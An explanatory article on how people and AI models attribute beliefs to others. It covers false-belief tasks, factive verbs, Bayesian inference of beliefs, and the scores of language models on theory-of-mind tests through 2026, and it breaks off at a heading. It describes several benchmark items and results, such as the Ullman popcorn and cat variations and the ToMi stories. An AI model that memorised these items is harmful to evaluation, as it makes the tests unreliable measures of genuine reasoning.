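# How AI systems represent and report what other people believe

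## What it means to report a belief correctly

Belief attribution means stating that a person or group believes something, as in "my sister thinks the shop closes at six" or "most farmers round here expect a dry summer". Historians, judges and negotiators make such statements as part of their work, and everyone makes them in everyday conversation. AI assistants now make them too, when people paste in an email and ask what the sender meant, or ask what the other party's voters think about immigration. People often act on the answer without checking it with the people it describes.

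These assistants run on language models, which are programs that compute how likely each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Developers set a model's internal numbers by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to be an assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score.

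A belief attribution involves a holder (the person or group whose belief is in question), an asker who wants to know about that belief, and the assistant, which reports it. The report is correct if it matches what the holder believes, even if the belief is false. For example, "Ptolemy believed that the sun goes round the earth" is a correct report of a false belief.

### Three claims about a rent cap

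In an invented example, a town is about to vote on a rent cap. Ruth opposes it and believes that building permits fell by half in a neighbouring town that adopted one. That town's records show a fall of a tenth. Sam, who supports the cap, asks an AI assistant what Ruth thinks.

Call the statement "permits fell by half" *p*. Three claims are now in play:

- *p* is true.
- Ruth believes *p*.
- The assistant accepts *p*.

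For the purpose of reporting beliefs, an assistant accepts *p* if it would answer yes when someone asks it directly whether *p* is true. This definition does not require any view about whether machines have minds.

Each claim can change without changing the other two. If the records had shown a fall of a half, Ruth would still believe what she believes now. If Ruth read the records and dropped her figure, the number of permits would stay the same. If the assistant also accepted *p* because its training text included a newspaper article with the wrong number, neither the permits nor Ruth's belief would be different. The three claims can therefore be true or false in eight combinations, and in all eight the answer to "does Ruth believe *p*?" depends only on the second claim.

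What a person believes is logically independent of what is true, but the two are statistically related. People form most of their everyday beliefs by looking at how things are, so those beliefs are usually true, and a well-informed assistant will usually share them. This agreement makes mistakes in belief attribution hard to see.

### Why false belief is the telling case

Suppose Ruth has ten beliefs about local housing, and nine of them are true. An assistant could ignore Ruth, look up the ten facts, and put "Ruth believes that" in front of each. It would be right nine times out of ten, and only its answer about her false belief would distinguish it from an assistant that had worked out what she thinks.

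Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, and use this to predict their actions. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach in four different ways. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to suggest that she credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it.

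The researchers themselves recognized two rival explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have been choosing what she would do in the man's place, which requires some grasp of what he wants but none of what he knows. The second possibility resembles a reporter consulting its own beliefs and attributing them to someone else.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was among the commentators who asked for a harder test, and later work usually credits his reply, *Beliefs about Beliefs* (Dennett, 1978). *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains the reasoning. An onlooker who knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone looking for food may expect that person to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the person believes. A prediction tests the understanding of minds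 only when it depends on a belief that differs from reality, because the belief and the facts then lead to different predictions.

*An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving with Dennett as guest, traces the idea to a puppet show that Dennett watched in 1964. The show also gave Dennett the idea that the test should look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter, because answers to verbal questions are too hard to interpret. Psychologists mostly ignored this second idea, but the concern remains and applies with some force to language models, whose tests consist largely of verbal questions.

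Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into an experiment with children in 1983. In the story they used, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. They have watched everything and know the chocolate is in the drawer, so they must set that knowledge aside to give the right answer, the cupboard. Psychologists call this a false-belief task because the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than on how things are.

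Each child saw two such stories. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain much of this, because when 4–6-year-olds pointed to the wrong place, they could still recall the original one about four times out of five.

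Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to send a rival to the wrong place. If Maxi wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard and wants to mislead his rival, he will say "the drawer" and accidentally tell the truth. Children who had understood where he would search got both the lie and the honest answer right 85% of the time. Once they knew what he believed, they could use it to work out what he would say.

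The best-known version came two years later, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for children with autism. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. Anne moves it to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, and younger children tend to say the box.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of this kind. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and the odds of a right answer nearly tripled with each further year. A child guessing between two places would be right half the time, so a child who is wrong four times in five is following a rule, which seems to be to name the place where the chocolate is. Children did about as well whether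 the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Young children who had just discovered sweets in a crayon box were as bad at reporting their own earlier belief, that it held crayons, as at reporting somebody else's.

A wrong answer may show only that the task is hard. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which nobody has a false belief. A camera takes a picture, the scene changes, and the child has to say what is in the picture. Bloom and German regard a right answer as much better evidence than a wrong one.

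### Ignorance, uncertainty and beliefs about beliefs

Even a right answer can mislead, because the classic story has only two hiding places. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports a research team's argument that many four- and five-year-olds pass by using a cruder rule. They reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know where the chocolate is, and that people who do not know get things wrong. With two places, the only wrong place Maxi could look is the empty cupboard, which is also the correct answer. When the team added a third place, the children picked at random between the two empty ones. Small changes in procedure can greatly change children's scores on three-place stories, so it is unsettled how many of them reason this way. However many do, the two-place design leaves room for a shortcut, a surface regularity that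 gives the right answer without any reasoning about belief.

The crude rule does not distinguish false belief from ignorance. Someone with a false belief has a definite but mistaken view, while someone who is ignorant has no view, so they act differently. A mistaken Maxi walks straight to the cupboard, while an ignorant Maxi might start anywhere. Children seem to recognize ignorance early. In an experiment that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had been absent when it was put there.

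An uncertain person has a view but spreads their confidence over several possibilities. Ordinary language has many words for such states. Premack and Woodruff list believing, knowing, guessing, doubting, and thinking one has a fair chance.

"Ruth does not know that permits fell by a tenth" is true, but it would also be true if she had never heard of the neighbouring town. Sam needs to know that Ruth has a particular figure in mind, and the sentence leaves that out. If Ruth said "I heard it was about half, but I'd have to check", then "Ruth believes that permits fell by half" gives the right figure but overstates her confidence.

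A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes, as in "John thinks that Mary thinks the shop is open". Perner and Wimmer studied how 5- to 10-year-olds understand such beliefs in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*. Children generally manage these cases about two years after simpler ones like "Mary thinks the shop is open". Adults can go further, though Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit at about four steps. Sam has a second-order belief before he types his question, because he already thinks he knows what Ruth believes, and his phrasing may reveal it.

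### Verbs that take a side

A reporter can state the holder's belief accurately and still add a claim of its own, usually through the verb. Linguists call a verb factive if it implies that what follows is true. The term comes from Kiparsky and Kiparsky's *Fact*, which contrasts "I regret that it is raining" with "I suppose that it is raining". Only a speaker who says the first takes it for granted that it is raining and comments on that fact.

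A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, and it survives when the sentence is turned into a denial or a question. "John doesn't regret that the door is closed" still presupposes that the door is closed. "Know" typically works the same way. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, gives the example "Fred knows that the earth moves". Anyone who accepts or denies this sentence can be presumed to accept that the earth moves. The same would hold for "Ruth knows that permits fell by half". If Sam replies "no, she doesn't know that", he disputes a claim about Ruth but leaves the false figure unchallenged. To dispute the figure, he has to challenge the wording.

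A speaker also can't easily deny what a direct statement presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) explains that a speaker can usually cancel a presupposition only when the phrase that triggers it is inside a larger construction, such as an "if" clause. For example, a speaker can say "If Ruth knows that permits fell by half, then I'm a Dutchman" without accepting that permits fell by half, whereas "Ruth knows that permits fell by half, but they didn't" sounds like a contradiction.

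In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 English expressions, including "know", "discover", "think" and "say". They found little support for a sharp line between factive expressions, which commit the speaker to the truth of what follows, and non-factive ones. Even "know" is sometimes used loosely. People say "everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" about a time before two doctors showed that bacteria cause them, and listeners understand that everyone was mistaken. Linguists also disagree about expressions of feeling. If Mary wrongly thinks it is Sunday and is glad that she can stay in bed, some hold that "glad" commits only Mary, and not the person describing her, to the claim that she can. So readers may disagree about whether someone who writes "Ruth is alarmed that permits fell by half" is endorsing the figure. "Believes" and "thinks" are safer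 because neither ordinarily commits the reporter to what follows.

### Getting Ruth wrong

A correct answer to Sam could be short: "Ruth opposes the cap. She believes that building permits fell by half in the neighbouring town after it adopted one." The assistant could add, as a separate statement of its own, that the records show a fall of a tenth. At least four other kinds of answer would be worse.

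- "Ruth is worried because permits fell by a tenth next door." This is the three-year-old's answer, with the fact in place of the belief. The number is accurate and Ruth does not believe it. Sam will go into the conversation expecting her to make a fuss about a small decline, and will be unprepared for the figure she does have in mind.
- "Ruth mainly wants to protect landlords." Here Sam gets back his own caricature of her. The answer describes a second-order belief of his, and he is unlikely to complain, because it is what he thought already.
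- "Ruth's concern is that a cap lowers the return on new housing, so developers build less and rents rise in the long run." This is a steelman, the strongest case for a position, whether or not its holders would make it. Ruth might agree with every word. But all that anyone knows is that she opposes the cap and believes a certain figure, and even to say that she opposes it *because of* the figure would be a further claim about her, which would need its own evidence.
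- "Ruth points out that permits fell by half." The belief is hers and the number is hers, but "points out" is factive, and the assistant has now endorsed a figure that the records contradict.

Different checks catch different errors on this list. Someone who compared the answers with the town's records would accept "a tenth" but object to "points out", which treats Ruth's figure as a fact. Ruth would see nothing wrong with that, but she would object to "a tenth" because she never said it.

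## Working out what someone believes from what they have seen and said

Sam might ask what Ruth believes about permits before she has mentioned them. The assistant then can't quote her, so it has to infer her belief from the information that reached her and from what she did afterwards.

Working out what someone believes is close to a mechanical procedure when the record says who saw what. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a story set in a café. A woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps the milk for oat milk while she isn't looking. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both watch the customer take the drink. The question is what the woman thinks the customer got.

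1. List the events in order: whole milk, swap, cinnamon, serving.
2. Mark the ones that she witnessed or that somebody told her about. That leaves out the swap.
3. Start from what she believed beforehand and update it with the marked events only.
4. Answer from the result: a whole-milk latte with cinnamon.

The same steps show that the man believes the drink is an oat-milk latte without cinnamon. The drink actually has oat milk and cinnamon, so both people are wrong about it. An assistant that described the actual drink when asked what they believe would be wrong about each person's belief.

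*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) argues that the third step needs a person's "information access history" rather than just a list of facts. This history covers what the person came across, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was. The paper gives the example of a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A woman who sees only the label believes the bag holds chocolate. If a friend she trusts had already told her that it held popcorn and that she should ignore the label, she would still believe it held popcorn after reading the label. An assistant that went by the latest thing she saw would get this second case wrong, as some language models have.

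### Where the procedure breaks

Often there is no record of who saw what, so readers have to infer it. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 20 people a story from ToMi, a large set of template stories modelled on the Sally–Anne test. Ethan leaves the front yard and goes into the kitchen, and then Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object out of a basket. According to ToMi's answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of answers agreed with the key, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. The story doesn't specify where the pantry is, but pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so readers seem to have assumed that Ethan saw the apple arrive.

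Someone can be near evidence and still not learn what it shows. In one test item in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a driver who cannot read is looking for the way to Leiden and passes a sign that points to it. Similarly, someone copied in on an email may never have opened it.

A person can see evidence without trusting it. Ruth could read the newspaper article about permits and dismiss it because she thinks the paper is unreliable. *MuSeToM* (2026), a recent test for language models, therefore has models judge whether a person who sees new evidence should change their mind and, if so, what they should then believe.

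The four steps don't account for forgetting, because they only add to or correct the picture of what someone believes. If Ruth read the article two years ago, she may remember that permits fell but not the figure.

Insincere speech is harder to handle. The procedure infers what people think from what they say, but when Maxi wants to mislead his rival, he names the place where he believes the chocolate is not. *OmniToM* (2026) has models label each belief in a story by its source, such as perception, memory, testimony or inference, and includes a separate label for deceptive contexts. If Ruth's landlord was in the room when she spoke against the rent cap, her speech is weaker evidence of her views. It is safer for the assistant to treat her speech as an action and weigh her possible reasons for it.

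### Reasoning back from what people do

Bayesian theory of mind, a framework that Chris Baker and colleagues developed in cognitive science, does this weighing with probabilities. It assumes that people act more or less sensibly given what they believe and want, and it reasons backwards from the act:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The middle term is the probability that someone with that belief would act this way. The last term is the prior, the probability of the belief before anyone saw the action, which the four-step procedure works out from the evidence that reached the holder. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities, one calculates the product for every belief under consideration and divides each product by the sum of all of them.

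Suppose a local newspaper published an article falsely claiming that permits fell by half. From what Sam says about Ruth's habits, the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that she read it. It also estimates that she would speak against the cap with probability 0.8 if she had read the article and 0.3 if she had not. Ruth then speaks against the cap.

- She read it and speaks: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- She did not read it and speaks: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

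The sum is 0.60, so the probability that she read the article is now 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. Her speech raised it from 0.6 because people who read the article are more likely to speak than people who didn't. If she had been equally likely to speak whether or not she had read it, the probability would have stayed at 0.6, no matter how passionate her speech was.

But 0.8 is the probability that Ruth *read* the claim, and Sam asked what she *believes*. Suppose that three in four readers believed the figure, that nobody could have got it elsewhere, and that readers who believed it and readers who didn't were equally likely to speak. Then the probability that Ruth believes it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The last assumption is doubtful, since readers who believed the figure had more reason to speak. Even so, stating without qualification that Ruth believes permits fell by half would go well beyond the evidence.

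### Keys, boxes and a player who knows everything

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tested whether people judge statements about belief in roughly this way. They showed 100 participants animations of a player crossing a maze to reach one of four gems. Locked doors blocked some gems, each door needed a key of matching colour, and some keys were hidden in closed boxes. Each participant saw 9 of the 18 mazes. At several points, participants ticked the gems the player might be after and rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

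In one maze, the player picks up a red key, which only makes sense if the goal is the circular gem. Reaching that gem also requires a blue key. The player then walks straight past box 1, and participants conclude that the player does not believe it contains a blue key. This conclusion depends on their judgment about the goal, because a player who wanted something else might have walked past the box anyway.

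The researchers' computer model follows the same reasoning. A language model first translates the English statement into a logical formula. A separate program then lists every combination of goal and box contents, and lowers a combination's weight whenever the player takes a step that would be odd if that combination were true. The model's rating is the share of the remaining weight on combinations in which the formula holds. The correlation between these ratings and the participants' was 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. A cruder version, in which the player always moves closer to the gem and never detours for a key, reached at most 0.19.

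Participants departed from strict probability in one respect. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1", so it should get a higher rating before the player has moved. Participants mostly ignored this difference. The model matched them better when it started every statement at even odds (0.92) than when it started every arrangement of keys as equally likely (0.86). The researchers suggest that people are willing to say someone believes something only when they have evidence for that particular belief. This is a sensible rule for an assistant too, since many claims are likely to be true of almost anybody.

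A large limitation of the experiment, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge, is that it could not separate belief from fact. The player knew where every key was, so working out the player's beliefs was the same task as working out what was in the boxes.

### The logic of knowing and believing

Logicians have a compact way to state what was missing. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Write K(Ruth, *p*) for "Ruth knows that *p*" and B(Ruth, *p*) for "Ruth believes that *p*". Three rules are enough here:

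- K(Ruth, *p*) implies *p*.
- B(Ruth, *p*) does not imply *p*, and *p* does not imply B(Ruth, *p*).
- Beliefs nest. B(Sam, B(Ruth, *p*)) is a second-order belief of Sam's, and it implies neither *p* nor B(Ruth, *p*).

The standard interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Ruth believes *p* if *p* is true in every world that fits her view of things. Permits fell by half in all of those worlds, so she believes they did, but the actual world isn't one of them. For knowledge, the set of worlds must include the actual one, which is why knowledge implies truth. A problem with this interpretation is that Ruth counts as believing everything that follows logically from her beliefs, even if she has never thought of it, because it is also true in all of her worlds. Real people do not draw every conclusion open to them, and an assistant that draws one on Ruth's behalf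 is no longer reporting what she believes.

In a later paper, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), the same team replaced the all-knowing player with one who is unsure what the boxes hold, can be wrong, and learns by opening them. The player "believes" a claim if they give it a probability of at least 0.75, thinks it "might" be true at 0.20 or above, and is "certain" at 0.95 or above. The team chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings. The player "knows" a claim if they believe it and it is true. This is a simplification, since a lucky guess would count as knowledge, and the researchers note that people also care whether a belief is justified.

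This time participants wrote the statements themselves, and about 200 others rated a selection of them across 20 mazes. The new model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.76. The earlier model's correlation was 0.10, down from 0.92 when the player knew everything. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.52 with the most helpful prompt. It often gave ratings of 0.8 or more to statements that people found quite unlikely, apparently because it gave too little weight to evidence against a belief.

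The method does not scale well. With only two or three boxes and four gems, the program had to evaluate up to 5,940 combinations of goals, beliefs and box contents. Nobody could list all of a real voter's possible opinions on housing this way.

### The curse of knowledge

All of these methods require the reasoner to set aside anything it knows that the holder doesn't. Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. The best-known evidence that adults have it in false-belief problems is a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt describe and repeat that experiment in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014).

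In an experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. The adults then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who read that the violin was in the red container gave red 34% on average, while those who read only that it was in "another container" gave red 23%. Vicki knew the same amount in both versions, so the participants' own knowledge had apparently influenced their estimates. Birch and Bloom found no such effect when the violin was in a purple container that stood somewhere else. They concluded that private knowledge distorts the estimate when there is also a plausible reason for Vicki to look in that place.

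Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran the experiment seven more times, with about 3,000 people in all. The effect was mostly in the same direction, but the gap between the two groups was 0.20 standard deviations across the seven studies, compared with 0.47 in the original. Only two of the seven found a statistically significant gap on their own. The cause is also in doubt, because in one of the repeats, participants who read only that Denise had rearranged the containers, with no mention of her moving the violin, also gave red a higher figure than the group who did not know where the violin was (29% against 22%). In adults, then, the curse seems real but weak, at least in this task. It may matter more in children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children pass a false-belief task as often as older ones when they have no private knowledge to overcome.

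Some language models show a far stronger version of this. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who could not hear or understand part of a scene. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse while a character who knows no Spanish stands nearby. A companion then asks that character what the two were discussing. The model playing the character has the Spanish sentence in its input. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin with a different hidden fact, which allowed Zhang to subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above. Yet when Zhang asked separately what the character could perceive, most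 of the models answered correctly, so they had identified what the character knew but still used other information when speaking as the character.

Five of the six commercial models in the study rarely leaked. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points in one condition, but at 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. Low leakage could depend on incidental details, though. Changing the input's layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage from 0 to 21 points. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 was nearly perfect on false-belief questions and showed no sign of the curse.

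### Adding structure to a language model

Developers can train a model on such problems, and other researchers study the circuits inside models that track who saw what. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and organises the work around it.

SimToM, the method in *Think Twice*, splits the task into two requests. The first gives the model the whole story and asks which events a character knows about. The second gives it only those events, along with the question. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4 got 26% right when it answered directly, 74% when it reasoned step by step, and 88% with SimToM. On a second set of stories, GPT-4 already scored above 90%, and SimToM did not improve its score. Wilf and colleagues also tried combining both steps in a single request with GPT-3.5. This worked much less well, presumably because the model could still see the events the character missed.

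A filter can also delete too much. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shows a case in which the model deletes an event the character knew about. Their method keeps the full story and has the model state what the character doesn't know, as in "Liam does not know Owen moved the radish to the bottle". This beat earlier prompting methods by 7.3% on average on false-belief questions. Zhang, however, found that giving a model only what its character observes stopped the leaks. The two results are compatible because a game records who could hear what, so Zhang's filter had reliable information, whereas SimToM relies on the language model to work out who knew what.

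SymbolicToM, from Sclar and colleagues, is built for nested beliefs. It keeps one graph of the true situation and others for what Bob believes, what Bob thinks Alice believes, and so on. Each graph links people, things and places with relations such as "is in". Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a box. The program updates the true graph, counts everyone still connected to the scene as a witness, and updates a belief graph only if everyone in its chain of beliefs is a witness. Bob's own graph therefore changes, but the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes still places the celery in the basket. To answer "Where does Bob think Alice will look?", the program retrieves the sentences behind that second graph and gives them to a language model with the simpler question "Where is the celery?"

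With these graphs, one version of GPT-3 scored 92% on ToMi, up 38 points. On longer stories that joined two false-belief episodes, GPT-4 went from 58% to 100%. A GPT-3 model trained directly on ToMi had scored 98.5% on the original stories but got only 51% on these, so it had mostly learned the template. SymbolicToM relies on stories being in chronological order, and it treats everyone present as a witness. Sclar and colleagues point out that "Anne is in the USA" does not mean Anne sees everything that happens there.

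SimToM and SymbolicToM both reason forward from what a person saw. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also reasons backward from what the person did. It has a language model propose a small Bayesian model of the situation, suggest a few candidate beliefs, and estimate each probability in the formula. The program then does the arithmetic. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as the person's goal, or goes back to an earlier event. Each extra variable carries a small penalty, so the program adds one only when it makes the answer clearer.

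In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM's first model included what she might have observed but not what she did, and it gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. Adding her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and the fact that she was using these roses raised the probability to 0.97.

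Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 81%, against 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it was using, and 65% for SimToM. SimToM did much worse on questions where a character's actions show that they have noticed a change. It got 25% of these right, against 64% for GPT-4o on its own, which suggests that its filter was removing changes the character had seen. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) likewise infers a person's beliefs from both what they observed and what they did.

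AutoToM needs about 30 calls to a language model for each question. It sometimes proposes beliefs that are irrelevant to the question, and its probability estimates can be inaccurate when several candidate beliefs are similar. Those estimates serve the same purpose as the 0.8 and the 0.3 in Ruth's case, and if they are wrong, the answer about her will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

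## How well language models do on false-belief tests

To test whether language models can tell belief from fact, researchers first used stories that psychologists had written for children. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some models passed. Others soon showed that small changes to the stories made the same models fail, and researchers still disagree about what passing the tests means.

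### Forty new stories and eight alterations

Versions of the Sally and Anne story are widely available online, so a model could answer questions about them from memory. To prevent this, a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote forty new stories for Kosinski (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In some, an object moves while a character is away, as in Maxi's story. In others, a container has the wrong label, and the model is asked what a character who has seen only the label thinks is inside. The 2024 version of Kosinski's study compared 11 models with children from earlier studies. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025).

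In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests, including false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. GPT-4 did as well as people or better. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of these tests came from earlier publications and were probably in GPT-4's training text. On questions that another team wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people. Memorization may therefore explain part of GPT-4's success, though probably not all of it.

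The best-known challenge came from Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, who altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one original, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first round of tests, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to John thinking that the cat is in the basket. Both answers are right for the original stories, but GPT-3.5 kept giving them after Ullman's changes made them wrong.

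| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% |
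| The question is what Mark thinks, and Mark moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5 answered correctly when the bag was transparent and the text continued "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", preferring "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had reversed the answer. An extra space should not have affected a model that was keeping track of what Sam could see.

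GPT-3.5's error in the last row is the hardest to excuse, because Mark put the cat in the box himself and the question doesn't require working out what he could see. The answer would make sense if GPT-3.5 had learned a rule from the many Sally–Anne stories in its training text that people in such stories look where the object no longer is.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine got a hundred products like 5 × 5 right but failed on 213 × 261, nobody would say it had learned to multiply with 99% success, because a machine that had learned the method could do both. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, and that the character's belief is true in the new scenarios (quoted in Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). Two stories are a small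 sample, but the test needs stories in which the character is right. A model that always answers with what the label says will pass every mislabelled-container story, and only a story in which the character knows the label is wrong can reveal this.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause of the errors by changing the transparent-bag story in small steps. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly. The models may therefore have lacked this piece of common sense but been able to track Sam's belief once it was supplied. This explanation fits the bag story well but accounts poorly for the errors on the story about Mark. Which step went wrong also matters little to someone who relies on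 the answer, because either way they are told that Sam expects chocolate when she can see popcorn.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Some psychologists suspect that people learn to reason about beliefs partly from patterns in the talk they hear about what others think. Testing a model trained only on text can show how much of this reasoning can be learned from such patterns. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character moves an object, either in front of a second character or while the second character is away. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the …".

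In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who completed the same passages were right about 82.7% of the time. Models' accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in their number of parameters.

For all 41 models, predictions of people's answers based on the model's odds for each passage improved when they also took into account whether John saw the move. The best model's odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage, so the language patterns these models had learned explain some of that variation but not most of it. However, these were fairly small models that answered without any reasoning, and a stronger one might explain more.

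Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in". The effect was no larger in people than in the models, so patterns in language could account for all of the effect in people. The verb "thinks" seems to make readers more likely to assume that John is wrong, even though it does not literally mean that.

#### Models that reason before they answer

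Developers now train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. In January 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reported tests of four such models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four got full marks on the ordinary Sally–Anne stories, as did Claude with its reasoning switched off. The researchers then wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, in case the models had seen the originals. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on these with reasoning and 7 without.

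Without reasoning, Claude failed an item about a man called Jake, who puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but changed its answer to toys when the researchers asked why. They gave it half marks, and they take such cases to mean that the model can solve the problem but doesn't do so consistently. On this view, reasoning makes an existing ability more reliable, and the failures Ullman found never showed that the ability was missing.

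The models still did poorly on two kinds of item. In one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the other, the flower is moved from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium. In both stories, Adu would see the flower as soon as he came back and looked. Every model scored zero on the chest story, and only GPT-5 got half marks on the aquarium story. The researchers suggest that one has to picture the room to see why these stories differ from the usual kind. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it treated the chest story as a classic false-belief task and so gave the classic answer.

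These two items are weaker evidence than they look. In Ullman's version of the chest story, the man looks around the room. The new version leaves this out but keeps the statement that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", so a careful reader could take the question to be about the moment Adu comes through the door.

The same study reprints some early-2025 results that show a larger problem. They come from a reworded version of ToMi, the set of template stories that includes the pantry example. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of questions correctly when the character's belief was false and 80.5% when it was true. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% and 36%, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored 99.5% and 28.5% at its highest effort setting. These two reasoning models usually described characters who were right as mistaken, an error that false-belief questions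 alone would not reveal.

#### Wider and newer tests

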